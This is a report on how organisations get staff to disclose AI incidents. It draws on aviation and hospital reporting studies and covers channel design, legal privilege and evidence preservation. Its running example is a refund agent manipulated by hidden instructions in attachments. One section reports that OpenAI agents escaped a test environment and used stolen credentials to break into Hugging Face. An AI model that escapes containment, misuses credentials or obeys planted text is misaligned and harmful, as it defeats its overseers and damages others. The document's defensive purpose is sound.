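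A threefold increase is still too large to put down to chance, and the most likely explanation is that Danish controllers disclosed more incidents. They are unlikely to have become three times as careless in a year, particularly when there was already concern that they were hiding incidents.

Reporting by pilots rose less. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a conference paper, compares the new flight safety reports with the occurrence reports that pilots had filed under the old voluntary system. The number rose by more than 75% over the first two years. This comparison is probably fairer than comparing 980 with 15, because pilots already had a form and were somewhat used to filling it in, although the new reports may have covered more kinds of event.

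Neither comparison isolates the effect of immunity, because immunity began at the same time as the duty to report and the guarantee of confidentiality. Naviair also ran an extensive briefing campaign and set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists. Controllers could report from any computer with access to the system, and they heard back twice, on receipt and after the analysis. No comparison group of controllers had the duty and the feedback without the immunity.

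The parts of the Danish system probably also reinforced each other. A pilot and a controller often see the same event, and each has to report it. If a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller is protected only if they report it too. The law therefore made it riskier to stay silent as well as safer to report. Immunity may have much less effect in an office where nobody else is likely to see the mistake.

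The EU has since adopted a similar combination in Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in aviation with just culture and requires the removal of identifying details. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as showing that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not show that the protection increases reporting. The regulation applied to all member states at the same time, so there is no simple way to compare states with and without it.

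### Hospitals

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. The better-led teams had higher rates of detected errors, though she had expected them to make fewer errors. An observer who did not know the rates then found that staff in some units talked about mistakes much more openly than staff in others, and the more open units tended to have the higher rates. Edmondson attributes this to good teams being more willing to reveal errors, rather than making more of them.

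This correlation comes from only eight units, which may have differed in other ways, but it is still a useful warning for organisations that compare departments. If the retailer rewards the team with the fewest AI incident reports, it may be rewarding the team that hides the most incidents.

For the 2012 study *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, by the inspector general of the US health department, reviewers searched the records of a sample of older and disabled patients on the public Medicare programme for cases in which care had harmed them. They then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their incident reporting systems, and only about 14% were.

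Hospital administrators said the rest were missing because staff had not seen them as reportable (62% of all events) or had not reported them this time, although they usually reported events of that kind (25%). (Percentages are rounded.) Even if fear explained every event in the second group and a promise of protection removed that fear completely, the systems would have captured only about 39% of harmful events. But these explanations came from administrators, and staff who were afraid to report may also have been afraid to tell them so.

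Reviews of why health workers stay silent find that fear matters. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) collected barriers to reporting from 110 articles. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, at about a fifth of all mentions, followed by the reporting process at about 15%. These figures measure how often researchers and staff mention a barrier, which may differ from how many reports it prevents.

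Many other hospital studies survey staff only once. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* (Yalew and Yitayew, 2021), for example, surveyed 319 health workers at an Ethiopian hospital. Such surveys can show that people who feel safe report more, but not whether they felt safe before they reported. Someone may feel safe because they reported an incident and received a friendly reply. Staff also describe their own behaviour, and those who think well of their hospital may overstate how often they report.

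Studies of hospitals that make changes are more informative. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review, describes two regional hospitals in Australia that introduced education, more ways to report, a new process for managing reports and better feedback. Reporting rates rose significantly among both doctors and nurses. The review does not list a promise of immunity among the changes, so hospitals can apparently increase reporting without one. But new ways to report may also offer protection, for example by letting staff report anonymously.

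The same review cites an anonymous survey in which 75% of Australian anaesthetists agreed that feedback, role models, legal protection, anonymity and clear guidelines were effective ways to improve reporting. Because that figure covers all five measures together, we can't tell from it how much weight anaesthetists put on legal protection.

Controlled studies are scarce. The Cochrane review by Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012), *Interventions to Increase Clinical Incident Reporting in Health Care*, found only four studies that met its standards, and they were too limited to support conclusions for practice. In *Intervention to improve adverse event reporting in the emergency department*, Poku, Bayuo and colleagues (2024) plan a new review of emergency departments that will pool results if the studies allow it. To isolate the effect of protection, a hospital group would have to promise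 protection to randomly chosen departments and give every department the same forms, training and feedback.

### Other explanations for the increases

A legal duty to report could explain part of the Danish increase, but it is unlikely to be enough on its own. New Zealand also requires people in aviation to report incidents. Its aviation authority says it does not normally use those reports for prosecutions, but aviation law still makes carelessness an offence. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the authority believes the offence makes many people hesitate to report. This is the regulator's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because a duty is hard to enforce when only the person who made the mistake knows about it.

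Publicity can also produce a burst of reports that fades when people lose interest. This is a concern with the Danish figures, which cover only the first two years, but it is a much weaker explanation for the American system, which still receives thousands of reports a month after 50 years.

Easier forms and better feedback are harder to rule out as explanations. They were part of the changes in Denmark and, in some form, in the Australian hospitals, and they address a reason for silence that immunity does not. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation reporting for the Dutch parliament, Hudson points out that people also stay silent because they are embarrassed, because the report would offend someone powerful, or because they expect nothing to change.

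Hudson illustrates the last reason with a petrochemical company, where a researcher compared the near misses that staff had reported with actual accidents. Equipment and design problems featured more in the reports than in the accidents, and organisational problems, such as conflicting goals, featured less. Staff seemed to report what they thought somebody could fix. At the retailer, staff might file many reports about a faulty attachment reader and none about a target that gives each clerk ten seconds to approve a refund.

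Staff who fear punishment need a different remedy from staff who think reporting is pointless, so it helps to find out which problem is bigger before choosing one. If staff already trust their managers but have never had a reply to a report, a promise of immunity will probably achieve little. A shorter reporting form won't help much where a manager has recently disciplined someone for admitting a mistake.

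### Whether immunity weakens accountability

In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end the original waiver, which he called "blanket immunity", because the FAA believed that it could not enforce its rules properly with the waiver in place. Pilots' organisations and others objected at once, and Bond settled for a compromise. The FAA's complaint was reasonable, because one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who had reported nothing and whom the FAA might otherwise have penalised.

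Protection from punishment may also be unfair to the people harmed. If a clerk's carelessness lets a fraudster empty a customer's account, the customer may not care that the clerk reported it promptly. Colleagues may also resent someone who appears to escape the consequences of repeated carelessness by confessing each time.

The best argument for promising immunity is that an organisation cannot punish a mistake it never hears about. If nobody would otherwise have discovered the incident, the organisation loses nothing by promising immunity and gains the information. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority follows this logic and generally does not prosecute inadvertent breaches it learns about only through a report, unless they involve gross negligence.

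The case for promising immunity is weaker when the organisation would have discovered the mistake anyway. A company that deploys AI and keeps good logs can often see which employee approved what, so it gives up more by promising immunity than an aviation regulator does when only the pilot knew of the mistake. But it may still learn something that the log cannot contain, such as why a clerk approved a refund or how the clerk understood the information on the screen.

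Punishing honest mistakes may also achieve little. Hudson argues that there is no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation professionals more careful, and that it may even lead them to concentrate on whatever might get them prosecuted. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, the psychologist James Reason estimates that organisations that have tried to separate culpable acts from honest mistakes judge only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events to be culpable. He calls this a general indication. If it is roughly right, an organisation can leave most mistakes unpunished and still punish the worst conduct.

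An organisation can also act on a report without punishing anyone. SKYbrary says Naviair may retrain controllers, limit the positions they work in or remove them from duty if they are no longer competent. These measures may feel much like a penalty to the controller, which is one reason immunity can never remove fear entirely.

It is still difficult to decide what conduct a promise not to punish should exclude. A promise that excludes "negligence" may exclude most of the mistakes an organisation wants to hear about, since nearly any mistake looks negligent to someone who knows how it ended. For this reason, New Zealand's authority tries to exclude only conduct that is reckless or worse. A limited promise of this kind seems worth making for most deployers, particularly where mistakes leave few traces.

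### How far the evidence applies to AI incidents

Neither the aviation and hospital studies nor surveys of AI use at work measure how many AI incidents staff disclose, but the surveys suggest that many employees have something to hide. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among those who used AI at work, more than half said they had hidden this and presented AI-generated work as their own, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes.

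An employee who secretly used a chatbot to draft a letter cannot report the chatbot's mistake without revealing the secret use. A promise not to punish the mistake would give this employee little reason to report it if the promise did not also cover using an unauthorised tool. The survey does not show how many of the mistakes went unreported, or whether people stayed silent because they feared discipline. Some may have corrected the error and carried on.

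Other people who notice AI incidents may have less to fear than a pilot. A clerk who finds hidden text in an attachment did not put it there, and may see the report as a complaint about a machine. But the AI agent may be a project that a senior manager has promoted and paid for. The clerk would then worry mainly about annoying the manager, which a promise not to punish mistakes does not directly address.

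AI failures are also hard to notice. In the refund case, nobody saw anything wrong for 47 days. This might suggest that the retailer should work on detection and worry less about disclosure. But a single report is often enough, because it gives engineers something to search for in the logs. The chance that at least one person reports is

1 − (1 − d)^k

where d is the disclosure rate and k is the number of employees who notice a bad refund, assuming that they decide independently.

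| Employees who notice | Chance of at least one report if d = 20% | Chance of at least one report if d = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 99% |
| 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |

If twenty employees notice the scheme and each decides independently whether to report it, the retailer will almost certainly hear about it, even with a poor disclosure rate. If only one notices, the retailer relies on that person to report it. A higher disclosure rate is therefore especially valuable for failures that few people notice, including many AI incidents. In practice, colleagues do not decide independently, and all twenty may stay silent if they believe their manager punishes bad news.

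Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an approach like aviation's could support reporting of serious incidents under the AI Act. This is sensible, but they argue by analogy. Researchers need to measure directly how often people disclose AI incidents and how protection from punishment affects that rate.

A large deployer could do this itself. The retailer might introduce a promise of protection in a random half of its service centres, and in the rest six months later. In both groups it would slip a few harmless test cases into the queue, such as refunds that clearly break the policy, and count how many of them staff report. Because the number of test cases is known in advance, a change in the agent's real failure rate could not distort the result. If both groups have the same screens and training, they should be about equally likely to notice the cases, so a difference in reports would mostly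 reflect whether staff disclose what they notice. Staff should know that the retailer runs such tests, because otherwise the tests could destroy the trust they are meant to measure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates how dismissals can raise fears about speaking up, although it concerns an AI developer rather than a deployer. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, it fired three people who worked on safety. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

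In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, three fired members of the safety team wrote that abrupt terminations like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they also said current employees were afraid to speak up, and denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

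Each described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak, the technical contact for METR, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with the group but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said the reason given was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting work, and said she had asked the IT department to remove it, without success.

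OpenAI rejects this version. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI described repeated violations that went beyond the work with the outside evaluators. In an internal memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader agreed with the three former employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

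OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The claim that the dismissals have silenced other staff is also unproven, because it rests on what the former employees say about their colleagues. There are no public figures for how many concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals, and even those would be hard to interpret, since the Hugging Face incident probably gave people more to be concerned about.

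OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but the dismissals may still have made other employees more cautious about reporting. People decide whether to report based on what they think will happen to them. When a company keeps its reasons for a dismissal private, its staff have to guess whether the person was dismissed for breaching confidentiality or for raising concerns.

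## Designing the internal reporting channel

On day 47 the retailer's clerk has to work out whether an odd refund is worth mentioning, whom to tell and what might happen next. A company can answer most of these questions in advance in a page or two, but several of the choices involve trade-offs.

### Who may report

Contractors should be able to report on the same terms as employees. If the retailer outsources its customer service, contractors may see most of the bad refunds. *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, the UK's version of the just culture rule in Regulation 376/2014, protects contracted staff from penalties by their employer or the organisation they provide services to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which is about AI developers, notes that covering contractors and third parties improves accountability but may require extra channels and legal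 arrangements. A deployer probably needs only a clause in the outsourcing contract and a reporting form that works without a company login.

Customers notice failures that staff never see, such as an AI agent wrongly refusing a refund. They will usually complain to the ordinary service desk, so the people who handle complaints need a quick way to forward the relevant ones to the internal reporting channel.

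Automated monitors can also report problems, such as a filter failing to run. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing programmes collect reports only from humans, and that attackers could abuse a reporting system to distract attention from real incidents. It is sensible to give automated alerts their own queue so that staff reports don't get lost among them.

### What to report

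Organisations that define incidents narrowly miss many of them. Unlike the inspector general's 2012 study of hospital reporting, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* covers other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of harm events, and in 46% of those cases staff had not considered the event to be harm.

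The instruction to staff could read: "Report anything an AI system did, or nearly did, that could hurt someone, cost them money or mislead them. You do not need to be sure the AI caused it." The instruction should also cover unauthorised use of AI by staff, which Mayer Brown's *Responding to AI Incidents* lists as a category of AI incident.

If a broad definition leads clerks to report every clumsy sentence the agent writes, nobody will have time to read the reports. One solution is to keep the definition broad but ask for particular kinds of event, such as attachments that contain instructions, for a few weeks at a time. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a similar approach, in which nurses on two hospital units concentrated on a chosen "Target Event". The nurses were enthusiastic, but the time per report rose from 10 minutes to 15.5, and their survey answers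 barely changed.

The clerk's form can be much shorter than that, with one sentence on what happened and the conversation number, because the logs contain most of the rest. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, found that complex forms, login problems and uncertainty about what to report discouraged staff from reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend broad categories instead of free text in standardised reports, to protect privacy. This suits reports that leave the organisation, but for internal reports, a clerk who has never heard of prompt injection can't choose the right category, so the incident team should add it later.

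### Anonymous, confidential or named

Confidential reporting, where only the receiving team knows the reporter's name, seems the best default. The team can ask the reporter questions, apply the protection rule and reply. Named reporting also allows this, but *Beyond the report* found that the lack of anonymity made clinicians less open, particularly about colleagues' behaviour.

An anonymous option is still worth having for people who don't trust the team. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of it was a deterrent in over 40% of cases. Those cases probably involved more conflict than a typical AI incident, but staff deciding whether to report may have heard of similar ones.

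Anonymous reports are hard to follow up unless the platform lets both sides exchange messages under a case number. It can also be difficult to keep staff anonymous once an investigation starts, as *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* notes. Detailed AI logs make this harder, because if only one clerk handled a conversation, anyone who can read the log can guess who reported it.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study an auditor who receives reports and chooses which organisation or team to inspect. If an inspection always follows a report, the inspection can give the reporter away. They prove that choosing some teams at random protects reporters only if nearly all the choices are random. Suppose there are ten teams, and the auditor wants anyone's chance of detecting a given report to be at most 10 percentage points higher than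 their chance of raising a false alarm. The auditor can then pick the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by pure chance.

Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports, and it works well when one team has far more reports than the others. Neither method suits a single report of a dangerous triage score, which a hospital has to follow up at once. A deployer can still review a few random cases from every team each week, so that a review does not always mean somebody filed a report. The deployer should also tell staff plainly that confidentiality has limits.

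### Who receives the reports

The person who receives incident reports should be outside the reporter's line of management and have no role in discipline. In the survey reported in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, only 20% of junior surgeons felt that people in authority were open to staff's concerns about patient safety. An AI incident team should also be independent of whoever pushed for the system, because a clerk has good reason to keep quiet about problems with a refund agent if the manager who bought it reads the reports first.

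A small organisation may not have anyone independent enough to receive reports. It could use an outside service, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests for AI developers, though an outsider may not understand the system well enough to ask useful questions. Whether internal or external, the recipient needs a named contact with the authority to pause the AI system. Without one, even a trustworthy recipient may be unable to act on a report.

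Under Article 16, designated people may see names, and other staff may see them only where an investigation absolutely requires it. The retailer's engineers can usually work from the conversation number alone.

### A protection rule, tested on four cases

This draft covers employees and contractors:

1. The company will not punish anyone for an honest mistake that comes to light through an AI incident report or investigation.
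2. It will not punish a breach of company policy, such as using an unapproved AI tool, if the person reports it before they know of an investigation.
3. Please report promptly, but a late report still counts.
4. The rule does not protect anyone who intends harm, knowingly takes a serious and obvious risk, or hides, destroys or falsifies evidence.
5. A panel outside the person's line of management decides whether point 4 applies. The company may still retrain people or change their access.

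| Case | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest mistake.** A clerk approves a bad refund because the screen does not show the hidden text, and a colleague reports it. | Protected | Point 1 also covers people who did not make the report. |
| **Late report.** A clerk notices a strange refund on day 20, worries about blame and reports it on day 47. | Protected | The clerk was slow but hid nothing. |
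| **Forbidden tool.** A nurse pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot, sees that the summary contains an invented allergy and reports it. | Protected | The nurse reported the breach before any investigation. |
| **Deliberate concealment.** A supervisor switches off the approval rule to clear a backlog, then edits the change log when the fraud comes out. | Not protected | Point 4 applies to the edit, even if switching off the rule was an honest mistake. |

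Late reports are the hardest case. Denmark's law protects people who report within 72 hours, and a similar deadline would encourage a retailer's clerk to report quickly. But a clerk who missed the deadline would have a reason never to report, and the retailer's logs would continue to expire. For most deployers it seems better to accept late reports, within limits. A nurse who knows that triage software is endangering patients and says nothing for weeks may be knowingly taking a serious risk.

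Protecting people who report their own use of a forbidden tool could weaken the ban. The rule limits this by covering only the use they report, so a nurse who keeps using the chatbot afterwards has no protection for the later use. The hospital's promise binds only the hospital. The hospital may still have to notify the data protection authority about the patient's notes, and it cannot stop the patient from suing or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

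Under a just culture, protection depends on what the person knew and did, regardless of the damage. Article 16 withdraws protection for wilful misconduct and for "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This threshold is much higher than ordinary carelessness. A clerk who approves a refund without opening the attachment has made the same mistake whether it costs €20 or €20,000. The panel could ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen and workload might have done the same, ideally before it learns how much the company lost.

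Article 16 also requires organisations to consult staff representatives before adopting such a rule, and lets staff complain to the aviation regulator if an employer breaks it. The retailer has no equivalent regulator, so a union representative or a board member could hear appeals.

### Triage, acknowledgement and feedback

Somebody should read each report on the day it arrives and check whether the system is still causing harm and which records are about to be lost. Either problem may require action before anyone understands the cause. The team can then decide who should investigate. Mayer Brown notes that the label on an incident often determines who responds and which procedure they follow. A bad refund looks like a customer service error until somebody finds the hidden text that caused it, so the report should go to both customer service and security from the start.

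The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) requires organisations to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Those limits are reasonable for a legal complaint but too slow for an AI incident when the organisation deletes its logs after 30 days. The channel can automatically send an acknowledgement with a case number within seconds, and a person can reply briefly within a week, even if only to say that the investigation is continuing.

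The final reply should tell the reporter what the team found and what will change, or why nothing will. Many organisations fail to do this. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, cites a survey of staff who had reported an incident. Only 28% had received feedback on the action taken, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 health professionals described problems with how their organisations processed reports. They mentioned the lack of concrete changes 19 times and blame or fear of consequences seven times. The group did not include people who were too afraid to report, so these counts do not show that fear matters less overall.

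### Blameless post-incident reviews

Software companies such as Google and Etsy popularised the blameless post-incident review in the 2010s. After an outage, the people involved meet to work out what happened, assuming that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew. Support for the practice comes more from engineers' experience than from controlled studies.

A facilitator who does not manage any of the participants starts the review by building a timeline from the logs. Each person then describes what they saw, what they expected and why their action made sense at the time. The group lists the conditions that contributed to the failure and agrees on changes, each with an owner and a date. The written review usually refers to people by role, and the company shares it widely so other teams can learn from it.

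In the refund case, reviewers would learn more by asking what the clerk's screen showed, how many seconds the clerk had for each approval and why the attachment filter skipped some types of file than by concluding that the clerk should have been more careful. Teams that avoid blaming people may be tempted to blame the model instead, but concluding that "the AI hallucinated" ends the inquiry just as early and gives nobody anything to fix.

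A company that runs blameless reviews can still discipline staff. If the timeline shows that somebody edited the change log, the facilitator should stop that part of the review and refer the matter to the panel. Participants need to know this beforehand, or they may feel that the company tricked them into confessing.

### Candid reports in court

Suppose the clerk writes, "I thought these refunds looked odd weeks ago, but the targets leave no time to check." The retailer needs to know this, but the statement would also help anyone who sues the retailer for negligence.

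Companies often send such material through lawyers to try to keep it out of court. US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representative prepares because it expects litigation. The leading case on corporate privilege is *Upjohn Company et al., Petitioners, v. United States et al* (1981), in which the US Supreme Court argued that people speak more frankly to lawyers when they do not fear disclosure.

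Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If the clerk describes the refunds in an email to the retailer's lawyer, the email may be privileged, but the opponent can still ask the clerk what happened and demand the agent's logs. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a plaintiff who wrongly relied on this distinction to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. Such notes may be protected even when the facts in them are not.

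An incident report does not become privileged just because a lawyer commissions it. Capital One, a US bank, already had an incident-response contract with the security company Mandiant when it discovered a data breach in 2019. Its law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services, and the bank gave the resulting report to regulators, an auditor and dozens of employees. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked much different without the prospect of litigation.

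Medibank, an Australian health insurer, had a similar result after a data theft in 2022. In *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia refused permission to appeal against a ruling that three reports by the consultancy Deloitte, including a "Post Incident Review" and a "Root Cause Analysis", were not privileged. Deloitte's engagement letter had described the "dominant purpose", which is the test for privilege in Australian law, as helping Medibank's lawyers. But Medibank had also announced publicly that the review would help it learn from the event, and had let a regulator comment on its scope. Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) notes that the original ruling accepted privilege for material from two cybersecurity firms.

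An internal investigation is more likely to be protected from disclosure if its purpose really is to get legal advice. *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US energy company FirstEnergy hired lawyers to investigate after federal prosecutors implicated it in a bribery scheme. An appeals court protected the results, even though the company later used the advice in business decisions and gave its auditor the bare conclusions.

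US hospitals have an additional protection, and the retailer has nothing comparable. The US Code makes "patient safety work product" privileged, including root cause analyses that a hospital prepares for and reports to a listed patient safety organisation. The other side can still obtain original records, so a hospital might be able to protect its analysis of a triage failure but not the triage log. According to Mitchell Williams' *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, information that state law requires a hospital to report is generally not protected either.

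For most incidents, the retailer should expect a court to see its reports and reviews. It is better to write them factually than to send every report to a lawyer, which would slow the response and probably fail to make the reports privileged. "The filter did not run on this file type" is useful to engineers and will do less damage in court than "we were reckless". If a serious claim looks likely, the retailer can ask lawyers to run a separate investigation while the ordinary review continues. The Supreme Court has called an uncertain privilege "little better than no privilege at all", so it would be wrong to promise the clerk secrecy just because a report might be privileged.

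Staff should also avoid drafting reports in a public chatbot. Arnold & Porter's *AI Confidentiality and the Scope of Privilege* (2026) describes the case of Bradley Heppner, a former financial executive who used the public version of Claude to explore defences to fraud charges. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the resulting documents.

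### Whistleblower law

The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection and data protection. They are protected even if they were wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it. According to Koivula and Koch, the protection has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so for now a nurse who reports faulty triage software may have to rely on the other listed areas for protection.

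Private organisations with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel with an impartial recipient. Staff may also go straight to the authorities, and a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent this if disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. If someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. People who report anonymously and are later identified keep their protection, but each country decides whether organisations must accept anonymous reports.

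The law leaves two gaps for AI incidents. First, many incidents, possibly including the 212 bad refunds, breach none of the listed laws. Second, the Directive protects people from retaliation for reporting, but not from discipline for their own earlier mistake. The draft protection rule addresses both gaps. The simplest design is one form for all reports, with the receiving team deciding when the Directive applies, because the clerk cannot be expected to know.

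### Estimating the disclosure rate

Suppose staff reported 24 AI incidents last year. An independent audit of the logs found 60, of which 12 were among those that staff had reported. The estimated total is

24 × 60 / 12 = 120

so staff reported about 20% of all incidents. The reasoning is that staff had reported 12 of the 60 incidents in the audit, or one in five. If they reported the same share of the incidents that the audit missed, their 24 reports represent a fifth of the total. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* traces this method, called capture-recapture, to the Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen, who used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

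The disclosure rate is higher than 20%, because staff never noticed some of the incidents. The audit can help estimate it by looking for signs that somebody noticed an incident, such as a clerk reversing a refund. If it finds such signs in 18 of the 48 incidents that staff did not report, staff noticed at least 30 of the 60 and reported 12, a disclosure rate of at most 40%. The rate would be 20% if they had noticed all 60, so the true figure for the incidents in the audit is between 20% and 40%.

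The estimate of 120 assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident in the audit is as likely as any other to be in the staff reports. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains how the estimate goes wrong if they are not. The table holds the true total at 120 and varies only the overlap.

| Relationship between the sources | Overlap | Estimated total | Estimated share reported |
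|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 120 | 20% |
| Both tend to find the same incidents | 18 | 80 | 30% |
| They tend to find different incidents | 6 | 240 | 10% |

The problem in the middle row is probably the most common, because large and obvious failures are easier for both staff and auditors to find. The organisation then overestimates how well its channel works. It can reduce this bias by thoroughly auditing a random sample of cases before the auditors see the staff reports. With a third source, such as customer complaints, it can also test for dependence between the sources.

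Both sources also need to use the same definition of an incident. Even then, the numbers are so small that sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 12% to 32% for the true share. The estimate can distinguish a poor channel from an excellent one, but it can't detect a small year-on-year improvement.

The calculation is worth repeating for different groups of staff. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* combined two registers that held 82,949 different work injuries and estimated that about 13,500 more were in neither. Under-reporting was about 23% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard jobs. A retailer that relies on temporary clerks might find a similar difference.

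### Signs of a failing channel

If all the reports are trivial but the audit finds serious incidents in the same period, staff may be using the channel only for problems that embarrass nobody. It helps to compare both the number and severity of incidents in the reports and the audit.

Some units may send no reports. A small unit can do this by chance, but if a unit of that size and workload would normally send three reports a quarter, the chance of getting none in a quarter is only about 5%. The incident team should talk to the staff there before treating the lack of reports as a good sign.

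A fall in repeat reporting is easy to overlook because new reporters can keep the total number of reports steady. If 40% of the people who first reported two years ago reported again within a year, but only 15% of last year's first-time reporters did, many of last year's group probably found the experience unpleasant or pointless. A nurse quoted in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African hospitals, said that reporting without getting feedback "really puts you down". The retailer could ask a few of the people who stopped whether they ever got a reply.

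Rewarding managers for low incident counts can ruin an otherwise good channel, because the easiest way to keep counts low is to discourage reports. The retailer could instead reward managers for making the agreed repairs on time.

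## Stopping harm without destroying evidence in the first hours

Once the clerk's report arrives, the retailer's engineers will want to stop the bad refunds at once. They could edit the agent's standing instructions so it ignores text in attachments, go back to an earlier model, or clear the agent's memory. Any of these might stop the harm, but each can also erase its cause before anyone has identified it. If an engineer overwrites the standing instructions, nobody can test the old ones. Clearing the memory deletes any note an attacker planted there. Rolling back a hosted model destroys less evidence if the supplier still offers the newer version, but an organisation that runs its own model may overwrite its only copy of that version.

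Security teams have long had this problem with hacked computers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has warned that some well-meant attempts to limit the damage change short-lived data and alert the attacker, according to HIPAA Journal. The warning accompanied a joint advisory with CISA's counterparts abroad. FEDagent's *CISA Releases Joint Advisory on Preventing and Handling Cyber-Attacks* lists some of the mistakes the advisory describes. One is blocking the attacker's infrastructure too early, which leaves defenders unable to see what the attacker does next. Another is losing important logs, which organisations should keep for at least a year.

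An organisation can often stop the harm without changing the part that failed. The retailer can revoke the agent's permission to make payments and leave its instructions, model and stored data unchanged.

### A procedure in seven steps

These steps stop continuing harm first, then preserve evidence roughly in the order it will disappear. The order is based on reasoning and security practice, not on trials. Two people can work on different steps at once. A close deadline changes the order. For example, if the nightly deletion job starts in twenty minutes, someone should suspend it before doing anything else.

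1. Limit the system's permissions or traffic. Note the old setting, then withdraw a permission, hold actions for approval or divert some of the requests. Use a control outside the model, because the model may not follow a new instruction. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, recommend being able to cut an agent off from one tool within minutes, without redeploying the whole application.
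2. Capture the volatile state. This includes open sessions, temporary files, the agent's memory, queued actions and any data that the next transaction will overwrite.
3. Record versions and configuration. Save the instructions, scaffolding code, model name, settings, permissions and filter rules themselves, as well as their version numbers. They last longer than a session, but the repair will change them.
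4. Suspend deletion everywhere. The logging system, the attachment store and the servers may each have their own deletion rule. Check the next day that the oldest record is still there.
5. Ask suppliers to preserve their records. Send written notice with the account, dates and request identifiers, and ask for confirmation. Ask also whether the supplier plans to change or retire the model.
6. Assign custody. Someone who is not repairing the system should take charge of the copies, hash them and record who opens them. A checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a team could prove that nobody tampered with its artefacts, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering.
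7. Repair the system. Develop the fix on a copy and keep the old version. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a new instruction, filter or model can change behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so the team should test ordinary requests as well as known attacks.

The person leading the response should record every action and when it was taken, from the start, because the responders' own changes will otherwise be hard to tell apart from the failure.

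### When to stop the system first

An organisation should stop the system at once, even if this destroys evidence, when people could be hurt while staff copy files and no narrower control would protect them. The same applies when an agent is causing irreversible damage, such as deleting records that have no backup.

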